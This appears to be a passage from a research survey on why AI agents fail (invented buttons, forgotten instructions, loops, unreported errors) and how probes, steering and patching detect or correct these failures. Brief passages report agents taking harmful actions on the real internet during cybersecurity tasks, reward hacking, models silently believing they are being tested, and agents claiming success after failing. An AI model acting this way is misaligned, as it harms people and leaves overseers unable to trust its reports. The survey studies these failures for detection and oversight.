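Even a correct count may reflect the benchmark's design more than the agent's behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined where harmful content came from in a collection of unsafe runs. Responses from online services delivered it in 84.9% of those runs, but the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

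Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should restore the agent's state from the middle of the run, change only that event in its history, and let it continue. Restoring the full state is hard. In a test where tools failed at random 20% of the time, 20 of 24 apparently identical copies behaved differently from the original run because they lacked the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

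### From behaviour to mechanism

The same logic applies to experiments on activations inside the model. Changing activations can show what causes a behaviour, whereas a probe alone shows only a correlation. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each of the four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Proposed mechanism | Evidence in language models | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing things | Familiar names switch off a default refusal | Causal in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Qwen3-1.7B works the other way round | Conjecture |
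| Losing information | The attention heads that retrieve earlier text miss it | Causal for finding a fact in a long text | Conjecture |
| Repeating actions | Attention heads copy earlier sequences | Causal in small models, mostly correlational in larger ones | Conjecture |
| Not reporting errors | Information about the error doesn't reach the output | Mostly correlational | An intervention improved answers about other agents' errors, in models of up to 7 billion parameters |

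### Inventing a link or a button

Agents invent many kinds of things. In one run annotated for *AgentRx* (2026), an agent that was supposed to give a website's home page made up a link to a different page, and another agent made up a Python script. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to fill in missing details with plausible values instead of asking the user.

How often an agent attempts invalid actions depends on the scaffold. In the web study by Aghzal and colleagues, 34% of actions were invalid when the agent had to write out the action and its target in full, but only 2% were when it picked a number from a list of valid actions. When the agent was still unsure, however, it tended to choose from the list arbitrarily.

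The best account of what happens inside the model began with *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024). It used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 to find directions in the activations that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made the chat model refuse questions about people it had facts about, or invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which suggests that chat training adapted an existing mechanism for recognising names to control refusals.

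Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead to a "can't answer" response are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport.

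This suggests that a natural error can occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write.

This account doesn't hold for every model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, which attempts an answer by default and needs a special signal to refuse. All 147 refusals concerned matters after the model's knowledge cutoff. The causal effect came from a single feature that promotes "as" and its Chinese equivalent, the words that begin the model's refusals. No feature marked invented answers, so a monitor could not rely on one to detect them in this model. The study suggests that the default depends on post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.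 If so, a developer could change the default without changing the architecture.

All of this work concerns facts about named people and things that a model learned in training, but an agent that invents a button is wrong about a page it has just received. Perhaps search boxes, for example, are so common on websites that the model assumes one is present without checking, much as it assumes it can answer questions about a familiar name. This is conjecture, because no experiment has connected the two kinds of error.

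### Losing information that is still in the context

Wang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent told to buy only new products. It applies the "New" filter, but after many pages it adds a "Renewed" item to the cart, even though the instruction is still in its context window.

Albayaydh and colleagues cite tests in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of tasks in a short context, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops, and rarely because they couldn't find a particular fact.

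Most of the work on mechanisms, however, concerns finding facts. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked models about it. They looked for attention heads that focused on each word of the hidden sentence as the model copied it into the answer. In four families of open models, fewer than 5% of heads did this consistently. Disabling these retrieval heads made the models miss the sentence and invent answers, while disabling other heads at random had little effect, which is causal evidence that performance on this task depends on the retrieval heads.

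One reason a retrieval head might miss its target is that attention weights add up to one, so every additional token competes for a share. If the relevant token's score is g higher than that of each of n other tokens, its weight is

w = e^g / (e^g + n)

With g = 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 others but only 18% among 100,000. Veličković and colleagues (2024) prove in *softmax is not enough* that if the differences between scores are bounded, attention must spread out in this way as the input grows.

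By the same formula, raising g by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) keeps the weight the same when the text becomes ten times longer. With g fixed, attention is certain to spread as the text grows, but training can increase g, so the theorem doesn't establish a low limit on useful context length. It is unknown whether this spreading causes the failures of current agents.

Better retrieval may not be enough either. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell with longer inputs even when models could retrieve all the relevant information. It still fell when the researchers masked attention to everything except the relevant text, so competition for attention can't explain that drop.

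The shopping agent's task also differs from a retrieval test. In the test, a question about the hidden sentence gives the heads something to match. A page that offers a "Renewed" item contains no question about whether the user wanted a new one, so the model has to recall the instruction without a cue. Retrieval heads may also be involved in that recall, but hidden-sentence experiments can't show whether they are. To test this, researchers would have to intervene at the step where an agent breaks an instruction it has followed until then.

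### Repeating actions and mistakes

In the web study, 10.4% of failures came from an agent taking the same action more than three times. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of 120 trajectories in which repeated actions were also one of the recurring faults.

Transformers have a well-studied mechanism for repeating text, called an induction head. Suppose the text contains "click Shop" and later "click" again. An attention head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Shop" indicates that it followed "click". When the model reaches the second "click", the induction head attends to "Shop" because it followed an earlier "click", and makes "Shop" more likely to come next.

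Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked induction heads to models' general ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Their evidence was strong and causal for small attention-only models, and mostly correlational for larger ones. *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes endless repetition of a phrase to induction heads whose influence on the output overwhelms that of other heads.

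Some evidence suggests that agents copy from their own history. When Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the action list in a web agent's prompt, they could change the agent's choice only if the list was the only source for that choice. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier in the run, and it recovered that value from its record of past actions. Copying helped here because it kept a valid action available. The experiment didn't identify which attention heads were responsible or examine loops.

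Loops may also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve copying. If a click changes nothing, the next prompt is almost the same as the last one, so a model that picks the most likely action will probably repeat the click. The claim that induction heads cause agents' loops is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by disabling the induction heads in a looping agent and seeing whether the agent escapes more often than when they disable other heads.

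The effect of earlier text on later behaviour is better established than the mechanism. Sinha and colleagues showed the effect by inserting errors into a model's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another example from *The Memory Curse* (2026), in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate in a game. Replacing nearly all of an 80-round history with made-up cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. Weaker models changed less. Because the history was still long, its content must have caused the change.

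An agent's earlier mistakes can also do harm through its environment. In *ChainSWE* (2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite, coding agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code left by their own earlier fixes. Changing the model's copying mechanism would not repair a file that the agent had already broken.

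### Errors that show in the activations but not in the answer

When an agent reports success after a failure, it may have had no sign that anything was wrong, or its activations may contain information about the error that is missing from its final message. In the second case, a probe could detect the failure even when the agent's stated confidence is useless.

Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the activations of small Mistral and Llama models to predict whether the models' answers were correct. The signal was strongest at the words that contained the answer itself, such as the name of a city. In some cases, the activations pointed to the right answer even though the model kept giving a wrong one. But these results are correlational, and probes trained on one kind of task often worked poorly on others, which is evidence against a single, general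 signal of truth.

The finding extends to larger models. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang et al., 2025) trained probes on reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the probes could predict whether the answers the models reached partway through their reasoning were correct. Many agent tasks lack the clear intermediate answers that mathematics and logic problems have.

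In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave small open models transcripts of failed agent runs and asked which step had caused the failure. They also trained probes on the models' activations to identify that step. The probes did much better than the models' written answers.

The researchers then tried to get this information into the model's answers. They found attention heads that tend to focus on the faulty step, and others that strongly influence which step number the model writes. They used a vote across the first group to pick a step, then steered the second group towards that step's number. They call this grafting. The table shows how often each method found the exact step, using the best of three ways of prompting.

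| Model | Runs (average length) | Prompting | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9 steps | 14% | 48% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 steps | 22% | 46% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 steps | 11% | 44% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 steps | 7% | 29% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 steps | 7% | 29% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 steps | 7% | 21% | 18% |

The grafting intervention shows that the votes contain useful information, but not that the models normally fail because the two groups of heads are poorly connected. Steering a model towards any step number should make it more likely to write that number, so the accuracy of the votes could explain the whole improvement.

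The comparison also favours the probes, because they learned from labelled runs and the prompted models didn't. A probe can pick up patterns in the benchmark, such as where in a run the faulty step usually comes, and the study has no baseline that uses position alone. The percentages also imply a test set of only 28 longer runs, so Qwen's improvement from 7% to 11% comes from a single extra run.

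The gap may be smaller for larger models. Just by reading the transcript, five leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, found the step in 43–52% of the shorter runs and 25–39% of the longer ones, about as often as the probes on small models did, or more often. Outside researchers can't probe these closed models to find out whether their activations contain more information than the models report.

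Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a strong reason to doubt such probes. They tested one on Qwen3-8B, using some failed runs in which researchers had inserted an error and others in which the agent had gone wrong by itself.

| Method | Inserted errors found | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 78% | 31% |
| Classifier using only the words of one turn | 66% | 20% |
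| GPT-4.1 reading the transcript | 48% | 55% |

The simple classifier can't compare a step with the rest of the run, yet it found two-thirds of the inserted errors, so many of them must be detectable from their wording. The probe probably relies partly on the same clues. On natural errors, the kind that matters in real use, GPT-4.1 did much better than the probe by reading the text. There were only 55 natural failures, and most were in different kinds of task from the inserted ones, which may partly explain why the probe did worse on them.

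The clearest evidence that models can recognise an error without reporting it comes from changing the text they read rather than their activations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment from *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning on mathematics and logic problems and presented them, word for word, as if they came from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented this way.

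Since the claim stayed the same, the label on its source must have caused the difference. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism, but activation patching could show which components restore the correction. The method suits this experiment because it works best when two prompts differ in only one respect.

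## Can interpretability explain a failure of a working agent?

Researchers can predict some of an agent's errors from the model's activations, and can correct some by changing those activations. Explaining an error is harder, because it means showing how the model made the wrong choice and what would have led it to the right one. Researchers may therefore be able to predict and correct an error without being able to explain it. Aghzal and colleagues reached a similar point in November 2026, when they tried to explain why a web agent acts on links and buttons that don't exist.

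### The invented search box

In a study of 300 tasks on live websites, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 2,071 recorded actions. In 32.6% of those actions, the model named an element that wasn't on its list of available actions, although the prompt included an instruction in capital letters to use nothing else.

Each entry on the list was a short record in JSON, a common format for structured data. It gave an action type, such as CLICK or TYPE, and a selector, a string that identifies an element on the page. The model had to copy one entry and could change only the text to type and a short explanation. In the CarMax run, it could have copied the entry for the "Shop" link but instead wrote a TYPE action for the missing search box.

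The researchers used the logit lens to see how such a choice forms. This method converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Before the model invented an element, layers 21 to 27 gave higher probabilities to general labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24, the most probable word was often the Chinese word for "search". Before the model named a real element, the same layers gave higher probabilities to words from the page.

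Aghzal and colleagues infer that the model forms a general idea of what to do but doesn't connect it to what is on the page. That fits the CarMax error well. But the model did make this connection in two-thirds of its actions, and an explanation would have to show why it didn't in the others.

### Predicting the error

Linear probes were trained on 1,433 actions to separate invented actions from valid ones, then tested on 356 actions from other runs. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe on layer 18 had an AUC of 0.80. Probes did better at the point in the reply where the selector begins.

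Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model has already committed to an invented action before it starts to write. The AUC alone doesn't show this, because the probe may be detecting conditions that make errors more likely. These could include an unusual page or a recent run of failures, since the prompt includes a verdict on each of the last three steps. A classifier given only such facts would be a useful comparison, but the study doesn't report one.

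At the selector, even the probe on the first layer did well. The first layer does little processing, so that probe probably relies on words the model has just written. For example, if invented actions are more often of type TYPE, that word alone would help the probe detect them.

### Correcting the error

Steering is a stronger test than probing. The researchers turned the probe's weights w into a direction

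v = −(w/s) / ‖w/s‖

where s is the spread of each activation in the training data and the minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. They then added αv to the residual stream, with strengths α from 10 to 80. The table shows the best result at each position.

| Start of steering | Format of the action list | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | JSON | 41.5% | 10.8% |
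| Start of the selector | JSON | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector's value | JSON | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Start of the selector | Numbered markdown | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The AUC of 0.80 and the 85% correction rate were therefore measured at different points. By the time the selector begins, the model has written its one-sentence thought, which often makes the coming choice clear. Steering before any output corrected less than half as many errors, but this is still evidence that something relevant to the choice is already present at that point.

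An action counts as corrected if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help, so an agent steered away from an imaginary search box might click on the privacy policy and still count as corrected. The percentages also fit a test on only 41 invented and 129 valid actions, in which case 85% would be 35 out of 41. The 85% is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so a fresh test would probably give a lower figure. Steering in the same direction at the highest strength corrected no invented actions and broke 97% of valid ones.

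For the test in the last row of the table, the researchers changed the list from JSON to numbered markdown, a plain-text format, and kept the selectors the same. The probes became much less accurate, and steering corrected 58% of invented actions instead of 85%. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction mixes information about errors with information about the format. That seems right, but the direction must also capture something the two formats share, because steering still corrected more than half of the invented actions in the new format.

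### Looking for the cause

The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so steering it successfully doesn't identify which parts of the model produced the error. *ReDeEP* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) had traced hallucinations to one candidate, feed-forward layers whose output overwhelms that of the attention heads. It reduced hallucinations by weakening those layers and strengthening the heads.

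Aghzal and colleagues tried dozens of versions of this remedy on the web agent. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. A version that also strengthened the heads in layer 27 corrected 5.9% of invented actions and broke 27.6% of valid ones.

The researchers also tried to cause the error by disturbing one component at a time. This could make valid actions invalid, but the resulting errors didn't resemble natural ones. When they amplified the feed-forward output of layer 15 tenfold, the model replaced a valid selector with "VAR-1" and a string of zeros. A natural error is more like "Search make, model, or keyword", which is sensible text for a box that doesn't exist.

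Activation patching pointed more clearly to a possible cause. In cases where the model had invented an element beginning with "Search", the researchers added noise to one part of the prompt and measured the probability of that word. Noise in the task description barely changed it, but noise in the action list cut it from about 0.69 to 0.33. Restoring clean activations then raised it by up to 0.36, almost the whole loss.

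That recovery came from restoring the output of layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers. Restoring activations this late nearly restores the answer itself, so the result confirms that the list matters but doesn't show where the model uses it. Restoring a single layer's attention output recovered at most 0.075, and restoring a single feed-forward output recovered at most 0.067.

Patching also does not show which property of the action list causes the failure. In the Eiffel Tower example, only the landmark's name changes, so the name must be the cause. An action list has many entries, and the model might invent a search box because no entry resembles one, because one entry partly resembles one, or because the list is long.

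The absence of the element the model would otherwise choose can't be the whole explanation for why it invents one. The researchers came close to testing this explanation when they took the model's chosen action off the list and ran the step again. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases and picked something else from the list in the other 62%.

Aghzal and colleagues also applied a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. The ten features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the errors. This is weak evidence against the method because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, where features for choosing an action from a list may never have formed. They also applied it only at layer 27, although their probes and steering worked best around layers 17 and 18.

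### Why runs are hard to compare

Most of the successful explanations of a model's behaviour concern short, fixed inputs. To study how a model makes verbs agree with subjects, a researcher can compare "the key to the cabinet is" with "the keys to the cabinet are" and look for the few components that respond to the difference. The same components usually matter across such sentences.

The web agent's choices seem to depend on many components at once. They also seem to depend on different parts of the prompt at different steps, sometimes the action list and sometimes the record of the agent's earlier actions. A method that averages over all steps would hide these differences.

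The context also changes after every action. After the researchers deleted an entry from the first step's list, the original and altered runs took the same next action only 28% of the time. The pages they reached shared about half of their combined vocabulary. Copying activations from one run to the other at that point would change hundreds of things at once, so researchers could learn little about any one of them.

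This obstacle is less serious for a single wrong step than Aghzal and colleagues suggest. In the 38% of cases where deleting an entry caused an invented action, the two prompts differ only in that entry. Replacing the deleted entry with a dummy of the same length would bring them close to the matched pair that patching requires. Such cases may not be typical, but they could show which components respond when a needed entry is missing.

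Researchers have no such pair for errors that develop over many steps. If a shopping agent forgets on page twenty that the user wanted only new products, a change on page one will probably lead it to different pages from then on. Researchers also can't return a live site to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend studying agent failures on a simulated site that saves its full state. That would let researchers return to an earlier state, but a change on page one would still probably lead the agent to different pages.

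Aghzal and colleagues also had no independent record of which input the agent relied on for any decision, so they couldn't have checked an explanation against the true one. They call for benchmarks of agent runs with known causes of failure.

### Other models and other errors

This evidence covers one small model from 2024 and one kind of error. Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents that write code, call tools or control robots present the same difficulties, but they base this on published descriptions of failures and ran no experiments on such agents. Their category of error may also combine different kinds of mistake. An action counts as invented if it doesn't match the list, so a miscopied selector is grouped with an imaginary search box. If the two have different causes, the search for a single mechanism could not have succeeded.

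The predictive result has held up best in other research, mainly on tool calls, where a model chooses a program to run and fills in its arguments. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) detected bad calls with up to 86.4% accuracy, using activations the model already computes while writing. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) trained probes on the last token of the prompt in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The probes for errors in tool choice had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.88.

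In each family, the larger model's AUC was 0.04 higher. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the web agent's model. The best layer was always about 60–65% of the way through the network, the same relative depth as layer 18 of 28, where the web agent's probe worked best. This suggests that the early signal isn't specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

These probes may also depend less on surface details than the web agent's. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on middle layers could detect types of tool-calling error absent from their training data. However, a probe that works on new types of error could still fail on a new prompt format.

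Some internal signals concern what the agent should do, as well as whether it is about to fail. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the activations can detect whether a task requires a tool, even when the model then makes the wrong choice. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies attempts to earn a reward without doing the task, and probes that detect it. Both papers identify information that the agent has but doesn't act on properly, though they don't show why.

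### Readable neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that interpretability research had been studying the wrong parts of models. A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers had mostly turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders because many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things.

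In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata calls this a misreading. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

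*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among its specialised neurons raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge using a neuron's description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

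Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so its effect is the same even though the inputs are unrelated. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

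That last finding is relevant to the web agent, whose error could be spread over many neurons that can each be interpreted. Aghzal and colleagues disturbed attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, which each contain thousands of neurons, and did not find a small set of responsible components. Studying neurons also removes the need for an autoencoder trained on the right data. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in January 2026 that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and had built a method that traces circuits through neurons (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

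Even if each neuron is clear, an explanation of one action in a leading model might involve more neurons than anyone could follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold, because larger models have far more neurons.

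Neuron-based methods have had some practical success. Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) is the most directly relevant to agents. It uses small sets of neurons to detect and steer three kinds of tool misuse. Like the web study, it is stronger on prediction and correction than on explanation. It also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which steering could switch tool use on or off, although the directions used were diffuse and differed between tools.

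### How much explanation is enough?

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain everything a network does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

A root cause can be much less detailed than a circuit. In September 2026, after Claude agents had taken harmful actions on the real internet during cybersecurity work, Anthropic identified two recurring problems: the model tended to disregard evidence that its surroundings were real, and it would do harm to complete a narrow task. A developer can act on these patterns of behaviour without knowing which neurons are involved. But they don't explain why the model disregarded the evidence in one run and acted on it in another, and the same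 gap remains in the CarMax case.

One way to narrow the gap is to translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other techniques. But training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the vector and doesn't directly reward accuracy.

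In August, Anthropic described a way to check whether such tools reveal causes. An automated system finds surprising behaviour in a transcript, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. A second agent reads the transcript and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, sometimes with the help of a tool that reads activations. If the tool makes these predictions more accurate, it provides information about causes that the transcript alone does not. For example, the second agent might predict whether the CarMax agent would still have clicked the "Shop" link if the label had been "Search cars".

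## Could findings about model internals improve scaffold design?

Some findings about model internals have improved agents in tests, mostly with small open models. A scaffold could use such findings in four ways. It could read a probe and, when the probe indicates a problem, retry the step, run a check or ask the user. It could also steer the model's activations during the run, arrange the context to suit how the model retrieves information, or offer actions in a format the model handles well. But few of these methods have beaten simpler ones that don't use the model's internals.

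### How steering can raise the error rate

The steering that corrected 85% of the web agent's invented actions also broke 7% of its valid ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the agent makes the error in the first place. If p is the original error rate, f the share of errors corrected and b the share of valid actions broken, the new error rate is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)b

Steering lowers the web agent's error rate from 32.6% to about 9.6%. But it would raise the error rate of an agent that invents only 2% of its actions to about 7.2%, because that agent has 49 valid actions that steering could break for every error it could correct. Steering helps only if p, the share of actions the agent invents without it, is above b/(f + b), where f is the share of invented actions that steering corrects and b is the share of valid actions that it breaks. Here that threshold is 7.6%.

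The break-even error rate rises when steering is less effective. It is 21% for steering at the end of the prompt, which corrected fewer invented actions and broke more valid ones. As models improve, their error rates may drop below the break-even rate, so steering that helped one model could harm its successor.

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, found more collateral damage in a different kind of decision, an agent's choice before acting whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. They trained a classifier on the model's activations to recognise common errors in this choice, and steered the model only when the classifier fired. On a test of 548 decisions, the small model Phi-3.5-mini got 264 right without steering. Steering corrected 107 errors and broke 52 correct decisions, for a net gain of 55. In the formula, f is 38% and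 b is 20%. At these rates, steering would harm any model that makes this choice wrongly less than about 34% of the time.

Steering also turned 46 errors into different errors. For example, a user might ask for a flight's status when the agent has no tool to look it up. The agent should decline, but it searches for flights instead. After steering, it asks for a flight number that it cannot use. This would count as a success if the only measure were whether steering stopped the wrong tool call.

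Some of the benefit of steering may come from disturbing the model in any direction. In Li and Li's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen directions gained 79 decisions, while ten sets of random directions of the same strength gained 25 on average and up to 50. On Mistral-7B, random directions gained 29 decisions on average, more than the 12 gained by the chosen ones. Without the random control, Li and Li would have credited the Mistral result to a finding about the model's internals.

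### Using a probe as a trigger

A probe that only triggers another response can't turn a valid action into an error by itself. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.80, like the web agent's probe at the end of the prompt. If its scores for valid and invented actions follow bell curves of equal width, an engineer can set it to flag 46% of errors and 10% of valid actions. The table shows how many errors would remain in 1,000 actions for an agent that makes 326 errors and for one that makes 20.

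| Response | Errors left out of 326 | Errors left out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steer every action | 96 | 72 |
| Steer only flagged actions | 203 | 19 |
| Ask a person about flagged actions | 176 (217 questions) | 11 (107 questions) |

The calculation assumes that the person is always right and that steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged actions.

The trigger lowers the break-even point for steering from 7.6% to 1.8%, but when errors are common, most of them remain. Asking a person removes nearly half the errors in both cases. But for the more accurate agent, 98 of the 107 questions would be about valid actions, and a user who gets that many needless questions will probably stop reading them carefully.

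The assumption about steering is too optimistic for the model that Li and Li studied. Their classifier flagged 93 of Phi-3.5-mini's correct decisions, and steering turned 52 of those (56%) into errors. Raising the classifier's confidence threshold didn't help. Even at 0.9, steering turned more than half of the flagged correct decisions into errors. Correct decisions whose activations resemble those of errors may also be the easiest to overturn. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), a paper on steering the agents in a team towards their assigned roles, also warns that indiscriminate steering may interfere with behaviour that needs no correction.

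A scaffold could instead discard each flagged action and ask the model again until it produces one the probe doesn't flag. This is safer than steering, but as with retrying until a test passes, more attempts can't remove the errors that the check misses. Assuming independent attempts, about 1.2% of accepted actions would still be wrong for the agent with a 2% error rate.

That error rate is high for a long run. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, the chance of failure over N steps stays below δ if each step allows enough attempts and the error rate among accepted steps is below δ/N. For a 90% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, that threshold is 0.2%, a sixth of the rate this probe achieves.

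### Accurate alarms that make agents worse

An alarm that predicts failure is useful only if the agent responds well to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from the text of an agent's run. The model doesn't use activations, but its AUC of 0.94 makes it a good test of what an accurate alarm can achieve. When it predicted failure, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the context.

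On questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7 lost at most 4 points with either response. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that agents usually failed, the warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 2.8 points.

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with the same break-even formula, applied to whole runs. Intervention helps if the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot on 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention helped.

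A more accurate critic would have helped only modestly. On the document questions, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would raise success by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would raise it by 7 to 11 points. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

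In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured directly when an intervention helps. They took 1,864 runs by two open models on three benchmarks and restarted the agent from every step except the last, each time with a corrective message. The message was a prompt to reflect, a critique, an action from a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

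They compared these endings with 14 measures of the model's uncertainty, calculated from its token probabilities. On the AppWorld benchmark, the measures together distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of up to 0.73. But the measures that were best at detecting failure weren't the best at finding the step where a message would help. Even the best measure for finding that step had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of intervening at each step.

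Finding the agent's mistake didn't identify the best time to send a message either. Messages sent after steps that a judge had labelled wrong helped less than those sent after steps labelled right. The judge usually placed the first mistake in the last third of a recoverable run, but messages helped most in the middle.

Li and colleagues trained a monitor to predict how much sending the agent a message would change the final score, and limited how many successful runs the monitor could disturb. It improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing (during or after a run), with gains from about 1 point to 26 and an average of 7.8. For one model on AppWorld, the success rate was 69.0% without intervention, 69.3% with a monitor trained to predict failure, and 73.4% with one trained on the measured effect of intervening.

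Researchers usually train probes to predict whether the model is wrong, but this result implies that a scaffold needs a prediction of whether a particular response would help. Li and colleagues' training method could use activations as inputs, but they used only token probabilities, so their study doesn't show whether activations would add anything. The method also requires many repeated runs for every new agent and benchmark.

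### Steering throughout a run

A scaffold can also steer the model continuously, rather than only after an alarm. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) stored activations from an agent's past attempts at many tasks. For a new task, their system retrieves the activations from the most similar past tasks and uses them to calculate the direction from bad behaviour to good. It compares either successful attempts with failed ones, or useful steps with repeated or invalid ones within a failed attempt. It then adds this direction to the residual stream at every token.

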